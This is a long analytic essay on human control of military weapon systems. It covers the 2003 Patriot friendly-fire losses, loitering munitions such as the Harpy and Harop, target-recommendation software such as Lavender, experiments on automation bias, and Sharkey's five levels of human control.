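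This kind of knowledge is hard to keep ready during a long watch. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to establish vigilance through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The losses did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that automation would leave crews with a difficult monitoring job and could require more training. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew has a veto. He doubts that any amount of training makes people reliable supervisors of such complex systems.

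In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey ranks human control in five levels and rejects the fourth, in which a weapon attacks unless someone vetoes it within a short time. He argues that people under time pressure suppress doubt and accept the first explanation that occurs to them, and gives the two Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns as an example.

The F/A-18 fits this description better than the Tornado. The British inquiry does not state which mode the first battery was in, but it describes the crew deciding whether to engage and then launching the missile. This resembles Sharkey's third level, in which a person approves a target that the computer has selected. He rejects that level too, citing experiments that found automation bias. Requiring operators to approve every engagement, instead of only letting them veto it, would therefore not have been enough to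 protect the Tornado.

### Open sea and crowded sky

Ships carry close-in weapon systems as a last defence against missiles. The American Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that can automatically detect, track and fire at an incoming target. Such guns defend against the low-flying missiles that Bode describes. If a gun first detects a missile three kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in ten seconds. An officer who spends eight of those seconds checking the target leaves almost no time to hit it.

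The same automatic function is much riskier over a coalition air base. The Defense Science Board compared Patriot's nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in Iraq with about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With around 60 Patriot units in the area, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could happen several times.

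Suppose that one friendly sortie in 5,000 produced a false missile track. Over 41,000 sorties, crews would get about eight false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The software would correctly classify 99.98 per cent of the friendly sorties, but a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be wrong almost half the time. The error rate is invented, but heavier friendly traffic does produce more false alarms. At the same error rate, ten friendly sorties would be very unlikely to produce even one.

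When a ship is far from other traffic, people can make most of the useful decisions before the missile appears. A commander can confirm that no friendly helicopters or airliners are nearby, set the sector and the period in which the gun may fire, and switch the automatic mode off when conditions change. The operator then watches for faults and can order the gun to stop, but does not need to approve each burst.

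A battery under busy flight routes also needs more human involvement during the engagement. The crew needs current IFF codes, a data link and time to query a doubtful classification. Planners need to route friendly aircraft around the launchers, and commanders need to decide which kinds of track require a call to higher authority. If there is no time for that call, the crew should at least know whether a launch order will prepare the weapon or fire it.

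Existing limits on ship defences follow much of this reasoning. The ICRC notes that armed forces aim such weapons at objects in places with few civilians, and that they mostly keep them in one area and switch on their automatic modes only for limited periods. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has suggested that Phalanx seems to be under meaningful human control for similar reasons. Lord Astor told the British parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise Phalanx to release its weapons. He did not specify whether this meant authorising each engagement or a period of automatic fire.

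Civilian aircraft also fly over the sea, and a slower human decision can still be wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Bode and Watts point out that the ship's instruments showed the airliner's movement correctly, but the operators disregarded them. Simply telling operators to be sceptical of the machine would not have helped both the Patriot crews, who trusted their equipment too much, and the Vincennes crew, who trusted theirs too little.

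### What changed after the losses

The quickest change came after the second loss, when the US Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every launch. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The war did not test the rule, because no more enemy missiles arrived for the batteries to engage. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

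The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit have a warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would give aircrew a chance to discover a fault before they flew towards a battery. The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and establishing safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It did not regard automation itself as a failure. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the task force judged eight of these engagements successful and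 the ninth probably successful.

The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and introduced training scenarios based on the 2003 losses. It also accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors showed crews how to question a classification. But Hawley reports that the courses did not get much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. During later software tests, crews continued to make similar mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

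### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts see the Patriot losses as part of the long shift that turned air defence operators into supervisors. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examined failures that brought down civilian or military aircraft. States continued to upgrade and use these systems despite the failures. Bode and Watts argue that, by doing so, states came to treat a minimal human role as acceptable without openly agreeing to it.

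If they are right, a treaty could require "meaningful human control" and change very little, because states would interpret the phrase to fit what their crews already do. American law offers some support for this concern. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire, but has not defined the term. Hawley writes that officials considered a similar requirement, for "positive human control", met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. American weapons policy also makes an exception for some supervised defensive systems.

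The evidence for a lower international standard is less complete than the evidence that supervision is difficult. Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, so their cases cannot show how often crews prevent a mistaken attack. It is also not clear that every incident involved automatic fire. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. By the Iranian account, the operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts think his system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched its criteria for a cruise missile.

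The American response in 2003 also complicates their argument. The Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire, which showed that it found the existing arrangement unacceptable. But the Army made only limited changes to training, which suggests that it continued to rely on a supervisory role its own psychologist considered unrealistic. An international norm would be easier to demonstrate with evidence that governments knew about such weaknesses and defended the resulting level of control as sufficient.

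The main reply to Bode and Watts is that some attacks leave too little time for close human control. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that modern reaction times left "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that some attacks require near-autonomous defence. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed, and the delay would endanger the people they are defending.

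This is a good reason to allow automatic fire in such an attack, but it is a weaker justification for how the Army used Patriot in 2003, when nine enemy missiles arrived over about 30 days among thousands of friendly flights. The need for speed also cannot explain the missing IFF codes, the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles or the return route planned without regard to the batteries. People had hours or days to deal with those problems before the engagement, in which the crew had a minute to act.

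## Loitering munitions that search for targets

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area, find a target with its sensors and destroy it by crashing into it. Unlike a Patriot battery, which engages aircraft and missiles that come within range, it flies out to look for its target, and some can search for hours. Time can therefore pass between the last human decision and the impact, and the user's control depends largely on what can change on the ground in that time.

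The first loitering munitions date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when designers wanted to attack mobile air-defence radars. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes a description of such targets as ones "that you know are there, but not exactly where". Infantry and special forces now carry smaller versions as an alternative to mortars or artillery. Bode and Watts catalogue 24 designs, which at least 16 states have acquired. In a blog post, Bode and Watts (2023) list Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the recent conflicts where fighters have used them.

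PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) gives three reasons why older systems, such as defences against incoming projectiles, are easier to control. The user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, is close enough to notice when the surroundings change, and can understand a simple target profile such as a shell in flight. The first two reasons apply less to loitering munitions because these weapons travel, and whether the third applies depends on the weapon's design.

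### The Harpy: any matching radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, which carries a seeker for radio-frequency emissions. Before launch, its users choose an area for it to circle over and the frequency bands that will count as enemy radar. The Harpy flies to the area using a programmed route or GPS coordinates. When the seeker detects a matching signal, the Harpy can home in on the source without human supervision. If the crew switches the radar off, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling.

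The users therefore decide to destroy any matching radar within a given area and period, but not which one. Unless someone intervenes by radio, their last decision is the launch. IAI advertises a flight time of nine hours, so up to nine hours could pass between that decision and impact. In the early 2000s the company also developed a datalink that lets people designate targets remotely, so with that version the last decision could come during the flight.

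A military radar remains a lawful target wherever its crew parks it, but if the crew moves it from an empty hill to the yard of a block of flats, an attack might cause excessive civilian harm. The seeker would receive the same signal in both places. The Harpy can break off an attack if it loses the signal, but not in response to people arriving.

### The Harop: a target on video

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and gave it a daylight and infrared camera. According to the company, the munition flies itself to a holding area and waits. An operator at a ground station then directs it to the target area over a two-way link, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives. The operator can abort the dive and attack again with the same munition.

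Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator can exercise control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target and calling off the attack. In principle, the operator can call off the attack until shortly before impact. In the remaining seconds, a driver may pull up alongside the target or a passer-by may come round a corner. The camera usually covers less ground as it gets closer, so someone could come within reach of the explosion without appearing on the screen.

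A late veto also requires the operator to be watching that munition. The manufacturer WB Group claims one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. If all ten reached their targets within two minutes, the operator would have an average of 12 seconds to check each one.

### Drones that finish the attack without a link

Jamming can take away the Harop operator's veto. It can also make an ordinary remote-controlled drone useless, but reports from Ukraine describe a way around this. The pilot of a small attack drone chooses a target on video and locks the onboard software on to it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the software keeps tracking the target and steers the drone into it. The basic function is older than the full-scale war. In a 2020 interview that Bode and Watts quote, the marketing chief of the American manufacturer AeroVironment said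 an operator could lock on to a target and the aircraft would hold its position on it.

The pilot decides to strike one particular object, which is a more specific decision than a Harpy user makes. The pilot's last decision comes at lock-on or, if the link lasts beyond that, at the last moment when the pilot could still cancel. A drone that loses its link one kilometre from the target and flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs another 36 seconds to arrive. In that time a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres. A bus could stop beside the target, or wounded soldiers could crawl out of the target, and the pilot could not see this or respond.

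Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a homing missile. This is reasonable as long as the software keeps tracking the same object. But smoke or trees may briefly hide the target vehicle, and if the software then switches to the nearest similar shape, the drone will strike something that nobody chose. A drone that loses its link before lock-on and then searches for anything resembling a tank is plainly an autonomous weapon.

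These drones may differ only in their software. Bode and Watts quote AeroVironment officials as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with the company's Switchblade munition "pretty much exists today". This manufacturer's claim about what is possible does not show that anyone has flown such a mission.

### What outsiders can confirm

Crews may use a munition differently from how its brochure describes it. Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when armed forces run the Harpy and Harop in autonomous or manual modes. They cautiously conclude that fighters appear to have used loitering munitions against people and in cities. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the designs they catalogued, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

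The Ukrainian drones present a similar difficulty. Footage may prove that a drone hit a vehicle without showing whether the pilot or the software steered it over the last few hundred metres. Measuring accuracy after jamming would require independent counts of the attacks, including those that missed or hit the wrong object, because manufacturers have an interest in publishing the successes.

More recent assessments disagree about whether autonomous weapons of this kind are already in use. In 2025 the ICRC wrote that certain loitering munitions in service are autonomous weapons or become so in certain modes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says it would be difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon that has been successfully deployed.

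The disagreement is partly about definitions. The ICRC's category includes landmines, while Hepworth and colleagues discuss the fear of machines that roam a wide area for long periods without a supervisor. But a Harpy in its autonomous mode also nearly fits that description. Their statement is harder to accept because outsiders have so far been unable to verify that armies use the Harpy only under supervision.

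### How the setting changes the task

A military radar in a desert or at sea is the easiest case for a munition that searches on its own. The radar's legal status, like a warship's, is unlikely to change between launch and impact, and there may be few civilians nearby. But merchant ships and airports also have radars, so planners need to check that the chosen frequency bands exclude them. They also need to know how weather, decoys and other countermeasures might affect the seeker.

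Vehicles near a town are a much harder case. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon intended to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. Even if the target profile fits only tanks, the user still has to consider who might be standing next to one. A precise munition lands close to its aim point, but that doesn't protect civilians if it has targeted the wrong truck. Some manufacturers nonetheless market loitering munitions for use in cities and claim that precise strikes keep civilian casualties to a minimum.

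The length of the search also affects how well a commander can predict who will be in the area. The small Switchblade 300 can fly for less than twenty minutes, based on a comparison by Bode and Watts with a larger drone. A person walking at five kilometres an hour could cover about 1.7 kilometres in twenty minutes, but 45 kilometres during the Harpy's advertised nine hours. A commander who has watched a road immediately before launch may have a fair idea of who will be on it a quarter of an hour later. After nine hours, commuters may have replaced the night traffic, and observations from before launch are of little use.

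Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* points out that flight time limits how long a loitering munition can operate, while a mine can stay in place for much longer. Some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling. A second flight should require a new assessment, since the first covered a different period.

Yet the length of the gap is a poor guide on its own. More relevant changes may occur in 36 seconds beside a bus stop than in nine hours over empty desert. The commander has to ask what could change during the gap that would make the attack wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

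While the data link works, a Harop's operator can look at the street again before the munition dives and abort the attack if, for example, children have come out of a school. But the enemy decides when to jam the link, so the commander cannot assume it will work when it is needed. If an attack would be acceptable only with an operator able to abort it, the munition should not be able to continue without the link.

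### Can people exercise all their control before launch?

Some researchers argue that people can control a weapon without supervising it in real time. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that supervision tends to fail when one person oversees many machines, when events move too fast, and when they move so slowly that attention drifts. She proposes that commanders decide beforehand, when they have time to think and experts to consult, what the machine may do.

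The proposed "advance control directive" is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. It would record decisions about an autonomous system ahead of a period when people cannot intervene. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and others, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, its permitted missions and their limits, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures and the records needed for a later review.

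For a Harpy attack on desert radars, the directive might specify the frequency bands, the search area, the latest time for an attack and the information that would be grounds for cancelling the launch. Preparing it would make the commander address questions that an operator under pressure might never consider. Similar preparation could also have caught several of the failures behind the Patriot losses.

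Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification and make someone accountable for it. She does not claim that a directive makes every such weapon acceptable. She acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, but that much research finds they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and the earlier conversations rarely covered what actually happened. She expects planning for a confused and unpredictable conflict to be extremely difficult as well.

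Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. The restriction helps because a simple task can go wrong in fewer ways. The machine's consistency does not help much, because patients' directives often fail when the situation has changed, and a weapon that follows an outdated plan has the same problem.

Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for a looser arrangement. They take it from mission command, a military practice in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They would delegate to machines in a similar way. In their view, constant human control requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that armies want from autonomy.

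Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves the decision.

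Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is one. But if a munition followed a convoy beyond its permitted area and struck it during a break in communications, the commander could approve or condemn the attack afterwards but could not reverse it. A limit that the machine is allowed to relax when nobody answers also gives the commander less control than the order appears to give.

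A deeper disagreement is about how much a user must be able to predict. Hepworth and colleagues do not try to predict everything the machine will do, which they accept may be impossible. They want to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences, and to support this by training the people who work with it. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain amounts to firing blind. A commander can delegate to a human lieutenant without knowing what the lieutenant will do, partly because the lieutenant can recognise a surrender or a school outing that the orders did not mention. A machine would need a comparable ability before the comparison with a lieutenant could justify giving it the same freedom.

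With these munitions, it is also difficult to plan in advance for civilians who arrive later. The commander has to foresee that they might come, and the munition has to be able to detect them. An instruction to abort if anyone is within 200 metres would be useless on a munition that carries only a radar seeker. A camera makes the instruction possible, but the software may still misidentify what is in the image. Devitt herself describes a sensor that identifies a cardboard decoy as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence.

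Gunners also rely on advance control, since they can't recall an artillery shell, but the shell flies towards a point that someone has chosen and usually lands within a minute or two, so the original judgement has less time to become outdated. Human supervisors can make mistakes too, as the Patriot crews did. That is a reason to prepare well and improve supervision, but a current view of the target still gives more information than an old plan.

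The ICRC expects users to judge every possible strike before activation, but it also says that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own. These positions are compatible because users must still do everything feasible to stop an attack if they later learn that it would be unlawful.

The ICRC also considers the choice of weapon, anticipating the argument that cancelling an attack is not feasible when the link is down. If the army could have used another weapon that allowed someone to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require it to do so. It would then be hard to justify sending a Harpy without a link against a radar beside a town if a supervised munition could do the job. The choice would matter much less over open desert, provided the search were limited enough in area and duration for the commander to assess every likely strike.

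The ICRC notes that a 1907 treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them. The lock-on drones in Ukraine are instead meant to complete the attack after the pilot has lost contact. An army could keep much of that advantage and still program the drone to abandon the attack if it loses sight of the chosen vehicle, or if more than a set number of seconds have passed since the pilot last saw the vehicle.

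## Human approval of targets recommended by software

Some armies use software that recommends targets and leave people to decide whether to strike them. If a person approves every strike, this meets the simplest reading of human control. The approver may also have more time than a Patriot crew, because an army can usually wait before it bombs a house. The best-known examples are two systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The dispute about them is largely over how the approvers used that time.

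### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's public claim that the Gospel helps to identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly and reduces civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, about ten weeks into the war, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, but that total does not distinguish targets proposed by the software from others.

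Lavender was almost unknown until April 2024, when Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024), which did not verify the officers' claims, reports that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

The Conversation describes another system, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a man on Lavender's list returned home, often to his family. An officer who correctly confirmed that the man was a militant would still have had to judge, without help from the list, whether the expected harm to his family was excessive.

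### What the approvers reportedly checked

According to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure it was a man. Ynetnews reports that the army had approved wide use of the system after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the system's accuracy at 90 per cent.

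If that error rate held for the whole list, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman on the list, but not a militant's brother or a stranger with the same name. An officer who spent ten minutes on the same check would not have caught more of these mistakes.

The Israeli military disputes this account. Its statement, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military also said its rules require analysts to conduct "independent examinations" of targets. According to an interview with Abraham reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient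 or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military rejected "outright" the claim that the tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

These accounts are partly compatible, because officers can skip an examination that the rules require. But Abraham's sources also said that for a time the army did not require a thorough check, which contradicts the military's statement.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post article and conclude that the most quoted detail of the early reports, approval within seconds, was probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without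 access to the systems. Its author had first thought the Gospel had a limited role, but the reports on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, much of the human judgement happened before any name reached an approver. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list with a larger share of mistakes. The approver needs to know what level the commander accepted, because a check that is adequate for a short list of near-certain cases may be far too weak for the longer one.

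### Why decision aids matter to the debate about weapons

Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons, because the software only proposes a person or a place as a target, and people then decide whether to attack and with what. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover them.

Systems that recommend targets still matter to the debate over autonomous weapons, because many proposals for controlling those weapons rely on a person approving the attack. If officers can approve a target without judging it, a rule that requires approval has the same weakness whether the recommendation comes from a database or a drone. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, take the old objection to people pressing a button when a computer prompts them and apply it to software that helps commanders decide. They warn that people could supervise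 the software's output without understanding it or being able to intervene.

Kahn and colleagues write that the United States reportedly made extensive use of its Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran, giving commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before that war, an American corps using Maven had matched, with twenty people, the work of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the larger staff did, only about a hundredth as many people are there to notice them.

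People also make terrible targeting mistakes without such software. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which US forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target and killed 42 people. A good decision aid might have prevented the attack, but the case for using one depends on whether people notice when its advice is wrong.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

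*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 preprint; journal article 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly hidden. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

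Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 per cent as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

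The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct out of five when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. To make the stakes vivid, they reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could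 then change the answer and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot's human appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. In the laboratory, participants who reversed their answer were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot while still doubting the answer.

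Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Participants could not check the robot's advice against the marked images, which were no longer visible. They did not know that the advice was random, nobody told them which answers were correct, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It was reasonable under those conditions to give the advice some weight. But a human approver in the same position would offer a commander little protection against bad software, however seriously they took the job.

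Kahn and colleagues ran the aircraft test at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues considered only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

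They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the distrust. The totals of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the others are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include trials in which people kept an answer the AI had agreed with.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it comes from students who volunteered for a short online exercise with no lives at risk. They were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The test covered only mistakes caused by bad advice, not failures to act because the software gave no warning.

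The cadets' results may differ from those of Holbrook's participants partly because the cadets were better able to check the answer. They could compare an aircraft's tail with a drawing, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. The people, tasks and measures also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the evidence helped.

People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants considered military dilemmas with advice from a robot or a person. The study reports that many doubted the machine's moral understanding, and none of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. People may more readily accept software's answer to a question that looks factual, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. One Israeli soldier quoted by the London Review of Books had "much more trust in a statistical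 mechanism".

### Do training and interface design help?

The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training reduces automation bias. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. The comparison group's rates barely differed, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparison group tended to agree.

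Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that training caused the difference. Researchers would have to randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then test them with faulty advice. The earlier nine-country survey is a reason to run such a trial before depending on a short course. If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, such a course could make some officers trust AI more without teaching them to recognise its mistakes.

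A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective interface designs prompt users to engage critically with the system's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that dashboards meant to explain a system make the operator's task more complex, which can weaken control.

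Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting advice. For example, an interface could require a period of deliberation before showing the recommendation, or show it only on request. Such steps reduced overtrust in one experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants had to answer before the robot did, and most of them still deferred to it when its answer differed. Asking approvers for a first opinion is therefore unlikely to be enough if they have no evidence to support it.

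### What would make an approval count

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that people need enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make a moral decision. Guidance for approvers would have to turn those conditions into instructions that someone else can check.

A minimum time per target is the easiest instruction to write, but an officer can wait out the time without looking at anything. It would be better to list the questions an approver must answer and then measure how long competent people take to answer them. Whether an army has time to review every target this closely depends partly on staffing. The 22,000 targets struck by mid-December 2023 amount to about 320 a day. Reviewing each for an hour would have required about forty people working eight-hour shifts, a substantial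 but possible team for an army.

People who approve targets would also need evidence that does not just repeat the software's recommendation. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If a wrong phone record led the software to mark a man, an officer who checks the same record will see what looks like confirmation. Guidance could require at least one source that the software did not use, and a new check of who is in the building before a strike.

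A second reviewer is a weaker check if both reviewers have worked with the same software. In the civilian experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had used a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The second reviewer should therefore reach a view before seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

The screen should also show how uncertain the recommendation is, in terms relevant to the decision. A score of 87 means little unless the approver knows how often people with that score turned out to be militants, and how recently anyone checked. The approver also needs separate information about the man's identity, his location and the other people in the house, because the software may assign a near-certain probability to his identity without any data on who else is there.

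A heavy workload can defeat all these measures. In testimony that Ynetnews relays from other outlets, an intelligence officer said that "they were always pressuring us" for more targets. Under such pressure, every rejection makes it harder for the person supplying the targets to meet the demand. Guidance could cap the number of decisions per shift. Very accurate software needs particular care. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

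An army can check whether its approvers are paying attention. If a sample suggests that one recommendation in ten is wrong, a team that approves all of the next 1,000 has probably let through about 100 mistakes. Supervisors could also insert a few false recommendations, with safeguards to prevent any from leading to a strike, and count how many the approvers catch.

An approver must be able to refuse. An officer who needs a superior's permission to reject a target, or has to prove that the software is wrong, has much less authority than "approval" implies. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person without enough time or information can become a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. Guidance should let the approver reject a recommendation for insufficient evidence, and protect them from punishment for doing so in good faith.

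Refusing a strike can also lead to harm, since a militant who escapes may go on to kill someone. But in a planned attack on a house, the army can often keep watching and decide again later. The default should therefore be not to strike if the approver runs out of time or remains in doubt.

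## Two published schemes for matching control to weapon and setting

A naval gun that fires at missiles, a munition that circles for hours and a database that lists houses need different kinds of human attention. Researchers have proposed two ways to work out what each needs. The first ranks levels of control by how much of the attack a person decides, then sets a minimum level for each weapon and setting. The second combines limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates and supervision during use, until the users can predict its effects well enough to answer for them.

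### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired ICRAC, wrote his guidelines for the Geneva talks in 2018. He adapted the levels from research on how people supervise machinery.

| Level | What the person does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
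| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part, because the program selects the target and starts the attack | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction between two kinds of human reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow and takes attention and memory, so stress or haste easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is fast and produces an answer without a sense of doubt. It turns fragments into a story, so an observer may see people loading muckrakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. It also ignores missing evidence, so an observer may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter without looking around for other explanations, such as a wolf hunting his goats.

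Sharkey rejects levels 3 and 4 because they encourage this fast reasoning. Against level 3, he cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. He worries about ranked lists of targets even at level 2, because a hurried officer will tend to choose the first one.

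The experiments on automation bias support his suspicion of level 3, but they may not justify rejecting it outright. The West Point cadets could check their answers against a guide and seldom followed wrong advice, so the quality of an approval may depend on what the approver can check as well as on the level.

Read literally, the table also forbids a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, even with a supervisor. ICRAC had been more lenient about such defences in 2014, when it described them as working in "highly structured and predictable environments" with a very low risk of civilian harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) quote this passage in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*.

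### Too strict at sea, too lax in a town

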